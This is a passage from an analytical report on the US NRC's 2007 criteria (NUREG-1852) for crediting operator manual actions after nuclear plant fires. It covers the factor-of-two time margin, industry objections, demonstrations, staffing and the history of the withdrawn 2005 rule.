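The experts were not consistently cautious or confident, either. Expert 5 was by far the most pessimistic about the relief valves but slightly below average here. Expert 4 had the lowest revised estimate for the preventive relief valve action and the highest for the cooling water. The estimates seem to have depended a good deal on which mishaps each expert happened to picture.

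After discussing these results, many of the experts thought that a factor of 1.5 to 2 might be reasonable. They also remembered that some of them had wanted much more for the relief valves.

The fourth case was the harder version of the cooling water job, in which the fire has already closed three valves. Without the last two steps, its base time is 32 minutes. By then the panel had decided that the margin did not need to cover variation in fires. The experts discussed each step, and the facilitators recorded the range of their suggestions in minutes.

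| Step | Base time | Added for what the demonstration can't reproduce | Added for differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators reach the control room and get instructions | 3 | 1 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Operators go to their positions | 4 | 1–2 | 0.5–2 |
| Control room switches trains | 1 | 0.2–1 | 0–0.5 |
| Operator 1 pulls breakers | 3 | 0–0.5 | 1–3 |
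| Reopen three valves and restore flow | 12 | 2–6 | 2–3 |
| Operator 2 closes the connecting valve | 4 | 2–4 | 1–3 |
| Total | 32 | 6.2–14.5 | 5–13 |

The additions total 11.2 to 27.5 minutes, which raises the time from 32 minutes to about 43 to 60. The NRC calls this an increase of roughly 50 to 100 percent, but it is 35 to 86 percent.

The NRC may have left out the 5 minutes for detection, to which the experts added no time. The base would then be 27 minutes and the increase 41 to 102 percent, which would explain the upper figure but not the lower one. No base time gives both 50 and 100 percent, because the larger addition is about two and a half times the smaller. The NRC probably rounded the figures, again upward.

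The upper end is also unlikely, because it is the sum of the most pessimistic suggestion for every step. It may be higher than any single expert's total.

### From four cases to one factor

During the second meeting, the panel decided which uncertainties the margin had to cover. It decided that the time available, rather than the margin, should account for variation in fires and plant conditions.

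The panel wanted the demonstration to include the more predictable difficulties. If operators would probably wear breathing apparatus in a real fire, they should wear it during the timed demonstration, and talk through it if the job requires talking. They should start from as far away as is reasonable and take the worst route they might have to use in a fire. If smoke could seriously affect visibility, the panel thought the plant should get no credit for the action.

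The margin then had to cover only the variation between people and crews and the difficulties that even a careful demonstration leaves out, such as a stuck handwheel, a failed radio or water on the floor. The panel's result holds only if the demonstration accounts for the rest, so a plant that times its most recently trained crew on a clear route and then doubles the time has not applied the panel's method.

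The panel also wanted the margin to cover mistakes, such as an operator pulling the wrong fuse. In the four cases, the experts had mainly considered how much a fire might slow people down. They thought such mistakes were unlikely and expected operators to notice them, because someone has to verify each action. But correcting a mistake would still take time, and plants were unlikely to include such corrections in a demonstration.

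The panel did not specify how many minutes to allow for recovering from errors, but the need for some allowance helps explain why it chose a factor of "at least 2" when the two cooling water cases had given factors between about 1.2 and 1.9. In the fourth case, doubling the base time gives 64 minutes, 4.5 minutes more than the most pessimistic total. That might be enough time to recover from opening the wrong cabinet, but not to repeat the 12-minute valve job.

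The experts considered but rejected separate margins for simple and complex actions. They reasoned that the individual tasks are routine for plant staff, that complexity comes mostly from coordination, and that a multiplier gives a longer sequence more extra time. They applied the same factor to preventive and reactive actions.

A single multiplier doesn't fit the four cases equally well. Doubling the base time covers every estimate in both cooling water cases. In the preventive relief valve case it covers only one of the six revised estimates, and in the reactive case it covers none. The fit is poor for the short actions. The median addition was 10 minutes for the 9-minute action, 8 for the 4.5-minute action and 9.5 for the 24-minute action, so the extra time hardly depended on the length of the action.

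A plausible reason for this is that a locked door adds the same few minutes whether the task behind it takes 4 minutes or 40, and a factor of two allows only 4 extra minutes for a 4-minute task. A fixed allowance of about ten minutes would fit the first three cases better than a multiplier, and the NRC had mentioned a prescribed number of minutes as another approach. A fixed allowance fits the fourth case less well, since all the additions there exceed 11 minutes. Four cases are too few to decide between the two approaches, especially as the panel changed what the margin had to cover along the way.

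### Objections from the industry

The NRC's commissioners were cautious about the factor of two from the start. In January 2005, they instructed the staff that the proposed rule should describe a range of options for the margin without recommending one, and should ask the public for others (Vietti-Cook, 2005, *Staff Requirements*). They also toned down the claim for a factor of at least two. The staff had written that it gave high confidence of a low probability of failure, and the commissioners changed this to say that it made the actions "sufficiently reliable". The rule that the NRC (2005) proposed that March required a margin that reasonably accounted for all important variables, but gave no figure. The factor of two appeared in the accompanying draft guide.

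The factor of two nevertheless drew heavy criticism. When the NRC withdrew the rule in 2006, it reported that companies had called the factor arbitrary, unprecedented and inconsistent with other plant programs, such as emergency operating procedures. *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule* contains further objections and the agency's answers.

The criticism that the factor of two is arbitrary is partly justified. The factor is not based on measurements, and the panel's estimates could have supported 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the case. The claim that it was "unprecedented" is harder to defend, because the Nuclear Energy Institute's own screening guidance had used the same ratio a year before the panel met, though for a different purpose.

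The most substantial complaint was that the margin duplicated caution already built into fire analyses. Suppose an analyst assumes that a cable fails at the moment of the alarm, when it would really last 10 minutes. The operators then have 10 minutes more than the calculation shows, and doubling the action time adds further margin. Companies said they would have to rework their analyses at considerable cost, only to move existing margin from one place to another.

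The NRC largely accepted this point and let plants add time only for uncertainties that their existing analyses didn't cover. The agency still held that the time available should exceed the demonstrated time, because the effects of a fire, such as smoke, are uncertain.

Companies also objected to doubling the time for every action, since some actions matter far more to risk than others. The NRC agreed that a factor of two "may or may not be sufficient" and that the right margin depends on the plant and the fire. This allows a plant to argue for less than double and a reviewer to ask for more.

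The comparison with emergency procedures came up again in 2007, when the BWR Owners' Group complained in its comments on the draft of NUREG-1852 that plants do not have to work out the differences between crews for other accidents. The NRC answered that emergency procedures rely largely on actions in the control room and that there is generally no plant damage when crews use them. After a fire, both trains may be damaged, and the manual action replaces the barrier that would have protected one of them. This is a good reason to hold these actions to a stricter standard, although it isn't enough to determine how much stricter.

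The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns Browns Ferry, wanted the extra time to depend on the rest of a plant's fire protection, so that strong fire prevention or good sprinklers could reduce it. The NRC didn't offer such a reduction, replying that manual actions are typically less reliable than passive barriers and that a plant has to deal with the uncertainties in performing them.

### The advisory committee's comments

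The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which reviews safety questions for the NRC, considered the matter twice. Its *Draft Proposed Rule on Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions* (2004), a letter to the NRC's chairman, recommended publishing the proposed rule for comment and did not discuss the size of the margin. One member, Stephen Rosen, added that the NRC should judge each fire scenario individually. He thought the timeline analyses would be enough to identify actions that did not deserve credit.

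In *Draft Final NUREG-1852*, the committee's chairman, Shack (2007), agreed that actions must be reliable as well as feasible and described the extra time as a substitute for accounting for each source of uncertainty directly. The committee thought that setting this time takes "significant judgment", which methods from human reliability analysis could help to structure. It wanted the NRC to advise plants on the skills a team needs to set the extra time. It suggested including human reliability analysts on the team, partly because they know how expert judgments can be biased.

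Shack also reported that the NRC staff expected few actions to need the full evaluation, because many have ample time. For complex actions with little time to spare, the staff expected many plants to submit a request based on risk analysis instead. Within weeks, the staff revised the text to describe a suitable panel and to state that the rigor of an analysis should match the complexity of the action. In the memo *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on the Final Draft NUREG-1852*, Junge (2007), a member of the committee's technical staff, judged the response satisfactory.

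### An illustration, not a requirement

The NRC keeps the panel's work as an appendix in the final version of NUREG-1852, mainly to illustrate how one might think about the uncertainties. It states that plants need not always show a factor of two or use a panel, but they must still account for the uncertainty in the time required. The NRC describes at least two ways to do so.

One way is to use a deliberately conservative estimate of the time required. For the relief valves, a plant might have the operator start from the far end of the site and wear breathing apparatus throughout. If the action then took 14 minutes instead of 9, the plant could argue that the 14 minutes already cover most of what might go wrong, and compare that figure with the 20 minutes available.

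The other way is to take the time from an ordinary demonstration and add minutes for each uncertainty that applies. The same plant might add 3 minutes for a longer walk, 2 for the breathing apparatus, 2 for a faulty radio and 1 for going to the wrong cabinet first, which raises the total from 9 minutes to 17. The plant would have to justify each figure, and a reviewer could accept the time added for the walk but dispute the time added for the radio.

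Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's allowance of 26 minutes resembles this second approach. Walks back to the control room accounted for 15 of those minutes. Diagnosis and action took 34 minutes, so the allowance added 76 percent, less than the 100 percent that a factor of two would require. The shortfall made no practical difference in this case, because even twice the 34 minutes would have fitted easily within the time available.

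The choice of method matters much more for an action like the 9-minute one, with 20 minutes available. In its replies on the draft, the NRC said it had allowed this flexibility deliberately, after the industry objected to a single "objective" margin. As a result, two plants with identical times could defend different margins, and the reviewer would have to judge their arguments without a fixed percentage.

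## Staffing, working conditions and demonstrations

Extra time can make up for an operator's delay, but it doesn't help if the fire has jammed the valve or if nobody in the control room knows that the valve has closed. The other criteria in NUREG-1852 deal mainly with such failures. Most of these criteria come from a list that NRC staff had used to judge earlier requests. In *Risk Insights Related to Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*, Forester and Kolaczkowski (2003), who later helped write NUREG-1852, compared that list with fire risk analyses and reviews of real fires. They found the criteria reasonable but thought several needed more detail.

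### Reaching equipment that still works

Under the environment criterion, the plant has to consider whether smoke, toxic gas, heat, humidity, noise, darkness or radiation could stop operators or slow them badly. It has to consider these conditions at the equipment and along the whole route, including the way out, because operators can still be hurt while leaving.

Existing rules cover emergency lighting and radiation, but the NRC sets no numerical limits for heat or smoke. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked when a plant has to analyze heat stress, and how far it should assume smoke will spread from the fire. The NRC replied that both answers depend on the plant. NUREG-1852 cites studies of heat and similar stresses, but the NRC deliberately doesn't recommend one over another.

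The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that opposed the whole approach, argued that thick smoke is too unpredictable to allow for. The NRC answered that the demonstration and the extra time can cover such effects, and that a plant can't credit an action unless it expects conditions to permit the action. That is a fair answer for haze in a neighboring room, which would probably only delay the action. The NRC generally follows the expert panel and gives no credit for actions in thick smoke, but applying that rule still requires predicting where the smoke will go.

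The NRC and the BWR Owners' Group also disagreed about radiation dose limits. The NRC applies the limits for normal work because it classes fires as events that a plant should expect during its lifetime. The Owners' Group wanted the limit for accidents, 5 rem for the whole event, and estimated how rare a fire that requires manual actions would be. It divided 0.44 fires a year per plant by 40 fire areas, which gives about 0.01 a year for each area. It then assumed that one fire in ten is severe and that suppression fails in one severe fire in ten, which gives about one such fire in 10,000 years for a typical area. The NRC kept the normal limits, replying that its classification refers to the initial fire and not to what might go wrong afterwards.

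An operator who reaches a valve also has to be able to turn it. A hot short caused by a fire can bypass the switches that normally stop the motor at the end of the valve's travel. The motor then keeps pushing and may damage the valve too badly for anyone to move it by hand. The NRC therefore expects plants to check that the fire can't disable the equipment, or the power, cooling or air supply it needs for the action. Plants also have to consider whether the fire could block the usual route or affect the security doors.

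In general, plants get no credit for using equipment that the fire could reach. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that some plants already relied on operators to enter a burnt area and turn valves by hand once the fire was out, and that the NRC had accepted waits of 30 minutes to an hour or more. The Tennessee Valley Authority asked for a standard wait, such as one hour. The NRC refused to set one because it considered the effects of fires too hard to predict, and suggested alternatives such as a license amendment or a switch to NFPA 805.

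### Instruments that are wrong together

Instruments have to show the crew which action is needed, guide the person who does it and confirm that it has worked. Some actions need very little instrumentation. For a preventive action, the fire alarm may be enough, and an operator who pulls out a breaker drawer can see that the equipment has no power. The Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that cutting the power to a valve can also turn off the lights that show its position. The NRC revised its text so that a confirming instrument is called for only where the operator can't observe the result directly.

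Reactive actions also require instruments that show the crew which action to take. A 1984 NRC notice lists a minimum set of instruments for shutting down after a fire, including those for water levels, pressures and temperatures. Plants that protect only this set typically leave alarms, indicating lights and flow indicators exposed to the fire. The crew might then see that the water level is falling in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's coolant, but be unable to tell which closed valve is causing it. For each action, the plant therefore has to identify the readings that would lead the crew to take it.

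A reading that is obviously wrong, such as a needle stuck at the top of its scale, is less dangerous than a believable one. Forester and Kolaczkowski expected operators to recognize the first kind, at the cost of some delay. They were more worried about three other situations:

- A single alarm calls for immediate action, and the crew has no second instrument to check or no instruction to check it. A false high-temperature alarm could lead operators to shut down a working feedwater pump in order to protect it. The opposite can also happen, when a failed alarm leaves the crew unaware that it needs to act.
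- Equipment really does change state, but no alarm sounds. When a valve closes, the only sign may be that one small light goes out and another comes on.
- One fault corrupts several readings at once, and together they look normal.

An operator who doubts an instrument reading may check it against another that depends on the same faulty signal. For example, operators monitor both the pressure of the reactor's coolant and its subcooling, which is how far the coolant is below its boiling point. The plant's instruments use the pressure signal to calculate subcooling, because water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. If the signal is too high, the calculated boiling point is also too high, and the coolant seems further from boiling than it is. If an operator then checks the pressure reading against the subcooling, the subcooling value will seem reassuring. A shared power supply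 can cause a similar problem.

The NRC asks for instruments that are redundant or diverse enough for operators to detect a false reading and work out the plant's true state. Redundant instruments measure the same thing, while diverse ones measure different things or work in different ways. Two gauges with the same power supply can fail together, so a reviewer has to trace each reading back to its sensor, cables and power supply, and check whether one fire could affect all the instruments.

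If two independent gauges disagree, the crew knows that one is wrong but not which one. The NRC accepts sending another operator to look at the equipment, but the plant then has to count that person in its staffing and the trip in the time required for the action. For changes that set off no alarm, the plant might station someone beside the equipment or add a warning to the procedure that operators should keep checking it.

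Forester and Kolaczkowski advised analysts to assume that the crew will believe a false reading, and follow the procedure accordingly, when the error would not be obvious. This is strict but sensible, since operators normally have to trust their instruments. A time margin offers limited protection in such cases, because a crew that believes a false reading may never start the right action.

### Communications, tools and protective gear

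The communications criterion guards against people acting too late or in the wrong order. In the component cooling water example, operator 1 must not pull the breakers for train B's valves until the control room has the train running. A lost radio message would delay the whole sequence, and a misunderstood one could leave the valves in the wrong position without power.

Communication equipment that operators need must survive the fire and work in noisy areas, preferably as shown by a test under noisy conditions. An early draft also required plants to show that the fire would not cause electrical interference. The BWR Owners' Group said that nobody could demonstrate this, and that many fires would damage some communication equipment anyway. The NRC removed the reference to interference but still requires a working means of communication for any action that depends on it. Face-to-face instructions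 or runners may be enough if the plant allows for the time they take.

Breathing apparatus makes communication harder. As a rule of thumb, Forester and Kolaczkowski assumed that no form of communication is reliable when operators are wearing it. Four years later, the NRC let plants credit talking through a mask if trained staff had demonstrated it. Operators can also go to a clear area to talk, which takes longer. The later rule is better in that a plant can test it, but a test in a quiet corridor would show little about whether operators could understand each other while alarms are sounding.

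Some actions need a key, a ladder, a flashlight or a special tool for turning a handwheel or removing a breaker. The NRC wants this equipment kept in a fixed place that operators know, with regular checks that it is still there. Protective clothing and breathing apparatus have to be just as easy to find, and masks have to seal properly. Operators should practice the actual task in this gear because gloves make hands clumsy and masks restrict vision.

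### Procedures and training

A fire can produce conflicting signals, and a written procedure reduces the risk that operators choose the wrong action. The procedure should explain how and where to do each task and which tools to use, unless the task is part of the operators' ordinary skills.

For preventive actions, the NRC wants the procedure to include a step that starts the actions as soon as the crew has confirmed the fire, and instructions for equipment that has already moved. For reactive actions, the procedure has to describe the readings that should prompt the crew to act, including any backup readings. These readings could appear at any time, so the plant may need a "continuous action statement", an instruction that applies throughout the procedure.

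Crews may have to follow the fire procedure and the reactor's emergency procedures at the same time. Forester and Kolaczkowski recommended checking procedures for conflicts. An early action, such as cutting the power to a valve, can make a later one harder.

The NRC also asks plants to look for informal rules among their staff, such as beliefs about when it is safe to use water near electrical equipment. At Browns Ferry, reluctance to use water kept the fire burning for hours longer.

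Training lets operators practice and prepares them for events that don't follow the procedure. Because the same team won't always be on duty, each person should train for the range of tasks they might have to do. The BWR Owners' Group complained that much of the draft repeated existing rules on procedures and training. The NRC agreed and cut those parts, leaving mostly material specific to fires.

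### Enough people for the most demanding fire

A fire can start on any shift, including at night, when the fewest people are at the plant. The NRC therefore wants every shift to have enough qualified people for any of the fires in the analysis. If a fire in one room requires two operators outside the control room and a fire in another requires four, every shift needs four, even if the second fire is much less likely.

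The number of actions a plant can credit depends on how many people are available to do them at the same time. Forester and Kolaczkowski considered five actions that must all be done in the same period. A plant with ten people available could probably credit all five, but a plant with one might struggle to justify more than one or two.

An operator assigned to manual actions can't also be on the fire brigade for the same fire, or have security or control room duties that would interfere. Otherwise, the firefighting or the manual actions might suffer. If a night shift has seven people outside the control room and five of them form the fire brigade, only two remain for manual actions, even if all seven know how to do them. The Nuclear Energy Institute worried that this would bar plant operators from the brigade, but the NRC explained that they can serve as long as someone else covers their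 manual actions on that shift.

The draft of NUREG-1852 required everyone credited with a manual action to be on site at all times. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that some actions aren't needed for many hours, by which time the plant could have called in more staff under its emergency plan. The NRC agreed, and now accepts people who can arrive in time, if the plant justifies relying on them. But it still cites a section of Appendix R that requires the staff needed for hot shutdown, not counting the fire brigade, to be on site at all times. NUREG-1852 is not binding, so it cannot release plants from that section if they are subject to it.

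A shift can have enough people in total and still overload one of them. The NRC says no one should have tasks that cause excessive physical or mental stress, or that overlap in ways that make them hard to finish on time. It doesn't define "excessive", but it expects the plant to defend its assumptions. During a fire, staff may also have to check instruments, assess damage, restore power, notify the authorities and help injured colleagues.

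Crew habits matter too. Forester and Kolaczkowski mention supervisors who are reluctant to let people leave the control room, and crews that work through a procedure so methodically that they reach the important step too late. Neither problem would show up on a staffing chart, so they recommend watching crews in simulated fires where possible.

### How a demonstration works

A demonstration tests whether the people, equipment and procedures work together. Plants should not rely on an action until at least one established crew, chosen at random, has demonstrated it with the smallest permitted number of staff.

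The NRC wants the demonstration to begin with the signs of the fire, before any operator knows which valve to close. The control room crew should see the expected alarms and readings in the plant's training simulator. They have to recognize the problem, find the right procedure, and summon and direct the operators while handling their other duties. The operators go to the real equipment and do as much of the work as they safely can. Plant staff time the whole sequence, from detecting the fire to confirming the result.

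Like the expert panel, the NRC wants operators in a demonstration to start from realistic places and to use breathing apparatus if they would probably need it in a real fire. If the control room might not be able to reach them by radio, someone should fetch them. The plant should also reproduce the expected lighting and noise where feasible and safe.

The plant must not make the test easier by preparing for it. Tools and protective gear stay in their usual places, so operators have to fetch them. If a plant's handwheels tend to be stiff, maintenance staff shouldn't loosen one just before the test.

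If operators can only talk through a step because the reactor is running, the plant should collect several independent estimates of how long the step would take. Preferably, the plant should time the step when the reactor is shut down or the system is out of service. Forester and Kolaczkowski considered timed walkdowns essential because untimed estimates are so often too low.

The NRC's draft asked plants to choose a crew at random but also to consider how recently it had been trained. The BWR Owners' Group pointed out that a random choice can't take training into account. The NRC now asks only that plants not limit the choice to recently trained crews, so a recently trained crew can still be selected.

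The Nuclear Energy Institute objected mainly to the workload. It said that a typical plant may have 50 to 100 procedures for shutting down after a fire, and that plants train control room staff in the simulator separately from the operators who work on the equipment, so bringing the two groups together regularly would be a great burden. The NRC acknowledged that its demonstration might be more demanding than routine training, but again justified this on the grounds that the action replaces required physical separation.

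### Similar actions, repeats and failures

One demonstration can represent several actions if the tasks, timing, travel and working conditions are similar and the plant can justify the comparison. For example, closing a stiff valve at the far end of a building might represent closing an identical valve near the control room, but not the other way round. The demonstrated time would still have to meet the deadline for each valve.

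After the first demonstration, regular training and practice may be enough for simple actions. The NRC wants periodic demonstrations of complex actions, such as those that require people in different places to act in a fixed order, depend on interpreting many alarms, involve an ambiguous situation, or require delicate work under time pressure. The NRC's draft also listed actions that take a high degree of mental effort, but the NRC deleted this example after the BWR Owners' Group objected that it describes all emergency actions.

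The NRC sets no fixed interval for repeating these demonstrations and ties the repeats to each plant's training program. Forester and Kolaczkowski had suggested classroom training about once a year and a practical demonstration about once every two years. Repeating a demonstration gives operators practice and can also reveal changes in the plant, such as a new obstacle on the route.

If the crew can't complete the action in time during the first demonstration, the action isn't feasible as planned. The plant then has to change the action, justify a longer time available or protect the equipment in another way. If a later demonstration fails, the plant has to correct the action or whatever caused the failure. If the action still can't be completed successfully, the plant should switch to other protection, such as a fire barrier.

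The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC what counts as a high success rate and what a plant would have to do to stay within its safety case if a crew failed. The NRC answered only the first part. The NRC also leaves open whether a plant may repeat an unchanged action until a crew succeeds. One success in three attempts does not make an action reliable by the NRC's definition, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask for the results of every attempt.

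### Trading realism for extra time

The time margin has to cover whatever a demonstration leaves out, so a more realistic demonstration can justify a smaller margin. The BWR Owners' Group objected to simulating fire conditions inside a plant, because even fire brigades train with real flames only at separate sites. The NRC replied that it doesn't require such simulations.

Suppose an action takes 12 minutes without breathing apparatus and 15 minutes with it. One plant has its operators wear the apparatus and measures 15 minutes. Another times the action without it, measures 12 minutes and adds 3 for the apparatus. Both arrive at 15 minutes before allowing for anything else, but the second plant's figure relies on an estimate of the apparatus's effect.

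The trade does not work if a reviewer simply applies a factor of two. The first plant would need 30 minutes and the second only 24, so the less realistic demonstration would be easier to pass. A fixed percentage makes sense only if every plant demonstrates its actions to the same standard. The NRC's more flexible approach can avoid this problem if the reviewer checks what each plant left out of its demonstration.

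Extra time can make up for something a demonstration leaves out only if the omission would have caused a delay. Doubling the time doesn't help if the simulator shows a correct pressure reading where a real fire would have produced a false one, or if a valve would have jammed. The plant has to rule out such failures separately, so realistic simulated alarms and readings matter more than conditions that only slow the crew, such as a wet floor.

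### From one crew to all crews

The NRC maintains that a successful demonstration by one crew can support crediting the action for every crew. It argues that all crews receive training, the plant chooses the demonstrating crew at random, and the extra time covers differences between crews.

Random selection keeps the plant from choosing its best crew, but a single result does not show how much crews differ. A crew that takes 9 minutes could be the fastest at the plant or the slowest. If it is the fastest and the slowest crew needs 18 minutes, the difference uses up the whole margin provided by a factor of two, leaving no time for a faulty radio or a stuck handwheel.

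The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that licensing and training already ensure that operators are competent and fit. The NRC replied that operators will still vary somewhat. For a short, familiar task such as pulling a fuse, the differences are probably small compared with the extra time allowed, so one crew's demonstration is reasonable evidence that other crews can do the task too.

A demonstration by one crew is weaker evidence for reactive actions, which require the crew to work out what has happened, than for preventive ones. One crew may notice that a valve has closed, while another follows a false reading and never sends anyone to the valve. Extra time would help the second crew only if something led it to notice the mistake.

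The people on duty during a fire may never have worked together in that combination. Training individuals for several roles helps, but a demonstration by an established crew doesn't test how well an unfamiliar crew would work together.

Periodic demonstrations by different crews would provide more direct evidence, and the NRC expects every crew to demonstrate the more complex actions eventually. But it accepts demonstrations by as few as one crew per training cycle. At a plant with five crews and a two-year cycle, the last crew might not demonstrate the actions until eight to ten years after the first, and many of the original operators might have left by then.

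Plants could get some evidence sooner from tests they already run. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, plants periodically test individual operators on tasks such as removing breakers and operating valves by hand, and time some of these tests. The results could show how much operators differ on each task, but not how much crews differ in recognizing a problem and coordinating the response.

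## How regulators and plants have dealt with manual actions

By the time the NRC published its criteria in 2007, many American plants had relied on manual actions for years without asking the agency's permission. Between 2002 and 2006 the NRC tried to decide whether to forbid these actions, approve them one at a time or rewrite the rule to allow them.

### How unapproved actions spread

Much of the trouble began with Thermo-Lag, a material that plants had wrapped around cable trays and conduits to create the fire barriers that III.G.2 calls for. In the early 1990s it became clear that the material would not protect cables for the required time, and the NRC eventually told plants to replace it. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, assured Congress in March 1993 that "the basic standard has not changed" and that plants would still need one hour of protection with detection and suppression,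 or three hours without.

Several years later, NRC inspectors noticed that many plants had neither replaced nor upgraded the material. Some had written manual actions into their fire procedures instead.

The *Rulemaking Plan on Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*, from June 2003, describes how NRC staff thought this had happened. A plant would examine a room that contained both trains and work out what a fire there could do to them. The plant reasoned that the rating of the wrap no longer mattered if operators could get around the damage by hand. A standard license condition seemed to make the change legal, because it lets a plant alter its fire protection program without NRC approval if the plant itself judges that the change won't harm its ability to shut down safely after a fire.

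NRC staff speculated that Thermo-Lag accounted for most of the unapproved actions. The Nuclear Energy Institute disagreed, telling the agency in June 2002 that the practice was common before anyone doubted the material. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the actions were due to Thermo-Lag. If the institute was right, the actions were not just an inexpensive substitute for a failed product, and licensees had been interpreting the rule differently from the NRC for a decade or more.

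### Two readings of the rule

In a January 2002 letter, the institute argued that the regulations do not specifically prohibit manual actions, and that the NRC had implicitly accepted them at some plants without a formal exemption. It thought plants could use manual actions without approval as long as the actions did not impair safe shutdown. But it agreed that a plant must show that operators can perform them in the time available and under the conditions they would face.

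NRC staff asked the agency's lawyers, who advised that no reasonable reading of III.G.2 permits manual actions. In 2002 the agency told the industry that unapproved actions did not comply. At the meeting that June, the institute's representative said such actions were widespread, which NRC staff took to mean that most plants used at least some.

The lawyers' reading of the text was stronger. A rule that requires plants to use one of three protections doesn't need to list everything it excludes. The many exemptions the NRC had granted for manual actions also count against the industry's reading, because a plant doesn't need an exemption to do something the rule already allows. The industry's argument about past practice is stronger than its argument about the text. The NRC later blamed the spread of these actions on a misunderstanding of past practice and existing guidance, and it had published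 no guidance on which manual actions were acceptable until 2003.

Whether an unapproved manual action broke the rules was less clear for plants licensed after 1979, because Appendix R does not bind them directly. The answer depended on what each plant had promised in its license and how it had justified the change.

### The choice in 2003

NRC staff considered three ways out. They could enforce the existing rule, reinterpret it, or change it. The lawyers' advice ruled out reinterpretation.

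Enforcement would have meant treating every unapproved manual action at an older plant as a violation. The NRC staff thought this would improve safety slightly where plants responded by building barriers. But they expected most plants to apply for exemptions instead, and they expected to grant most of the requests. This would create a great deal of paperwork and leave those plants as they were. Staff also thought the industry would challenge enforcement as a backfit, a new requirement for an existing plant that the NRC normally has to justify by a substantial gain in safety. An internal NRC committee had already concluded that enforcing an existing rule was not a backfit.

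The staff preferred to change the rule by adding manual actions to III.G.2, along with criteria that plants could apply themselves. They estimated that this would take about three staff-years. They acknowledged that the public might lose confidence in an agency that responded to widespread violations by making them legal.

This reasoning depends on most of the existing actions being sound, which the staff did not know. They reported in the same plan that a limited number of inspections had raised doubts about whether some actions were feasible, and that it was unclear how each plant had checked feasibility. If a substantial share of the actions would have failed a review, enforcement would have improved safety more than the staff assumed.

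In March 2003 the NRC gave its inspectors interim criteria for judging manual actions. An unapproved action that met the criteria was still a violation, but the NRC treated it as having low or no safety significance. In a notice that November, the NRC (2003) went further and described unapproved actions in general as "typically a compliance issue", not a significant safety issue. Inspectors' findings support that conclusion for the actions they have examined, but are much weaker evidence about the rest.

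According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2003), the commissioners approved the plan unanimously in September 2003. Vietti-Cook, the commission's secretary, recorded that they also agreed to an interim enforcement policy. Under the staff's plan, this policy would have spared plants from penalties during the rulemaking if they had documented that their manual actions were feasible. The NRC never put the policy into effect, because the criteria kept changing and a plant that met the interim version might have failed the final one. It relied instead on the inspection criteria and on enforcement guidance from 1998. That guidance already allowed leniency for violations involving fire-damaged circuits, which covered the vast majority of manual actions.

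### Operators in place of barriers

Some of the staff's own doubts were about whether a general rule should allow manual actions at all. Until then they had treated manual actions as exceptions, and a general rule would imply that relying on an operator was as acceptable as relying on a fire barrier. They worried that plants might turn to operators again the next time a barrier material failed a test, and that a plant that took down a barrier to modify a system might never put it back.

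The staff also compared the risks of relying on fire barriers and on operator actions. Risk calculations typically assume that a rated barrier holds until the fire becomes more severe than the test the barrier passed, whereas a human action always has some chance of failure. On that basis, replacing a barrier with an operator action makes the safety equipment less likely to function. The staff nevertheless thought the overall increase in risk would be minimal if the action was feasible.

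The comparison favors barriers too much because it assumes that a rated barrier will hold, and Thermo-Lag had just shown that this assumption can be wrong. A fairer comparison would also assign a failure probability to the barrier. But a sound barrier still has an advantage over any operator, since it works even if nobody has noticed the fire or read the instruments correctly.

The staff's reliance on feasibility alone is also odd, since a feasible action may still fail often. By 2005 the agency had corrected this in a proposed rule that required actions to be reliable as well.

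### The 2005 proposal

In March 2005, the NRC proposed a rule that would have added a fourth option to III.G.2, which combined manual actions with fire detectors and an automatic suppression system. The criteria for the actions included a time margin and resembled those later used in NUREG-1852.

The proposed rule would mainly have changed who applied the criteria first. To get an exemption, a plant has to persuade the NRC in advance. Under the proposed rule, the plant would have judged its own actions and kept the analysis on file, and the NRC would have checked it during the fire inspections held every three years.

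Letting plants approve their own manual actions raised a legal problem. In the 2003 plan, the NRC's lawyers had warned that this was possible only if the criteria were objective and left little to discretion. Otherwise, a court might strike down the rule as too vague or as an unlawful transfer of the NRC's authority to the plants. A fixed margin of a factor of two would have satisfied the lawyers more easily than the NRC's proposed wording, a margin that "reasonably accounts for all important variables". The industry wanted more flexibility in the margin. A single rule probably could not have given plants both that flexibility and the freedom to approve their own actions. An exemption avoids the problem because the NRC itself judges the actions.

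The requirement for automatic suppression caused as much trouble as the margin. The NRC based it on the three existing options. A 3-hour barrier needs no detectors or sprinklers because a fire in a nuclear plant is very unlikely to burn longer than three hours, even if nobody fights it. The other two options need both. The NRC said experience inside and outside the nuclear industry clearly showed that people are less reliable than a 3-hour barrier, so it grouped manual actions with the two weaker options.

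Several commenters objected that sprinklers in the burning room do nothing to help an operator turn a valve in another part of the plant. The NRC replied that sprinklers slow the fire's growth, so the fire takes longer to damage the cables and the operator has more time. This is a good answer where fire damage sets the time limit, but a weaker one where the plant's analysis assumes that the damage happens at once. The operator then gets no extra time in the analysis, although the real fire may still be less harmful.

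The commenters also pointed out that the proposal was stricter than III.G.3. Under III.G.3, a plant that shuts down from outside the control room needs only a fixed suppression system, which can be manually operated. The NRC thought the practical difference was small because fire codes already require most gas systems to start automatically, and a fixed water system needs nearly the same pipes and equipment either way. But a plant that already had a manually operated system might have to make an expensive modification or request another exemption.

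Some companies wanted the NRC to drop the special rule for III.G.2 and publish guidance covering manual actions under all three paragraphs of III.G. They feared that criteria written for one paragraph would start new arguments about actions that the NRC had accepted under the others. The NRC saw some merit in consistency but was reluctant to apply the new criteria to old approvals. Doing so would be a backfit and might disqualify some existing actions and force plants to make very expensive changes. The agency added that recent inspections had not found major problems with manual actions.

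The two parts of that answer are hard to reconcile. If an action had to meet the criteria to be reliable, then existing actions that failed them needed closer review. If those actions were acceptable anyway, the criteria were stricter than safety required. The NRC could fairly say that a plant gets more benefit of the doubt for an arrangement the agency has already reviewed, but that argument concerns law and cost rather than safety.

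### Why the NRC withdrew the rule

The NRC received about 80 comments from 14 people and organizations. According to the NRC, companies and the Nuclear Energy Institute said that installing automatic suppression would be costly without clearly improving safety. They also objected to the time margin. Some argued that the rule was a backfit, because earlier NRC guidance had allowed operators to protect redundant trains.

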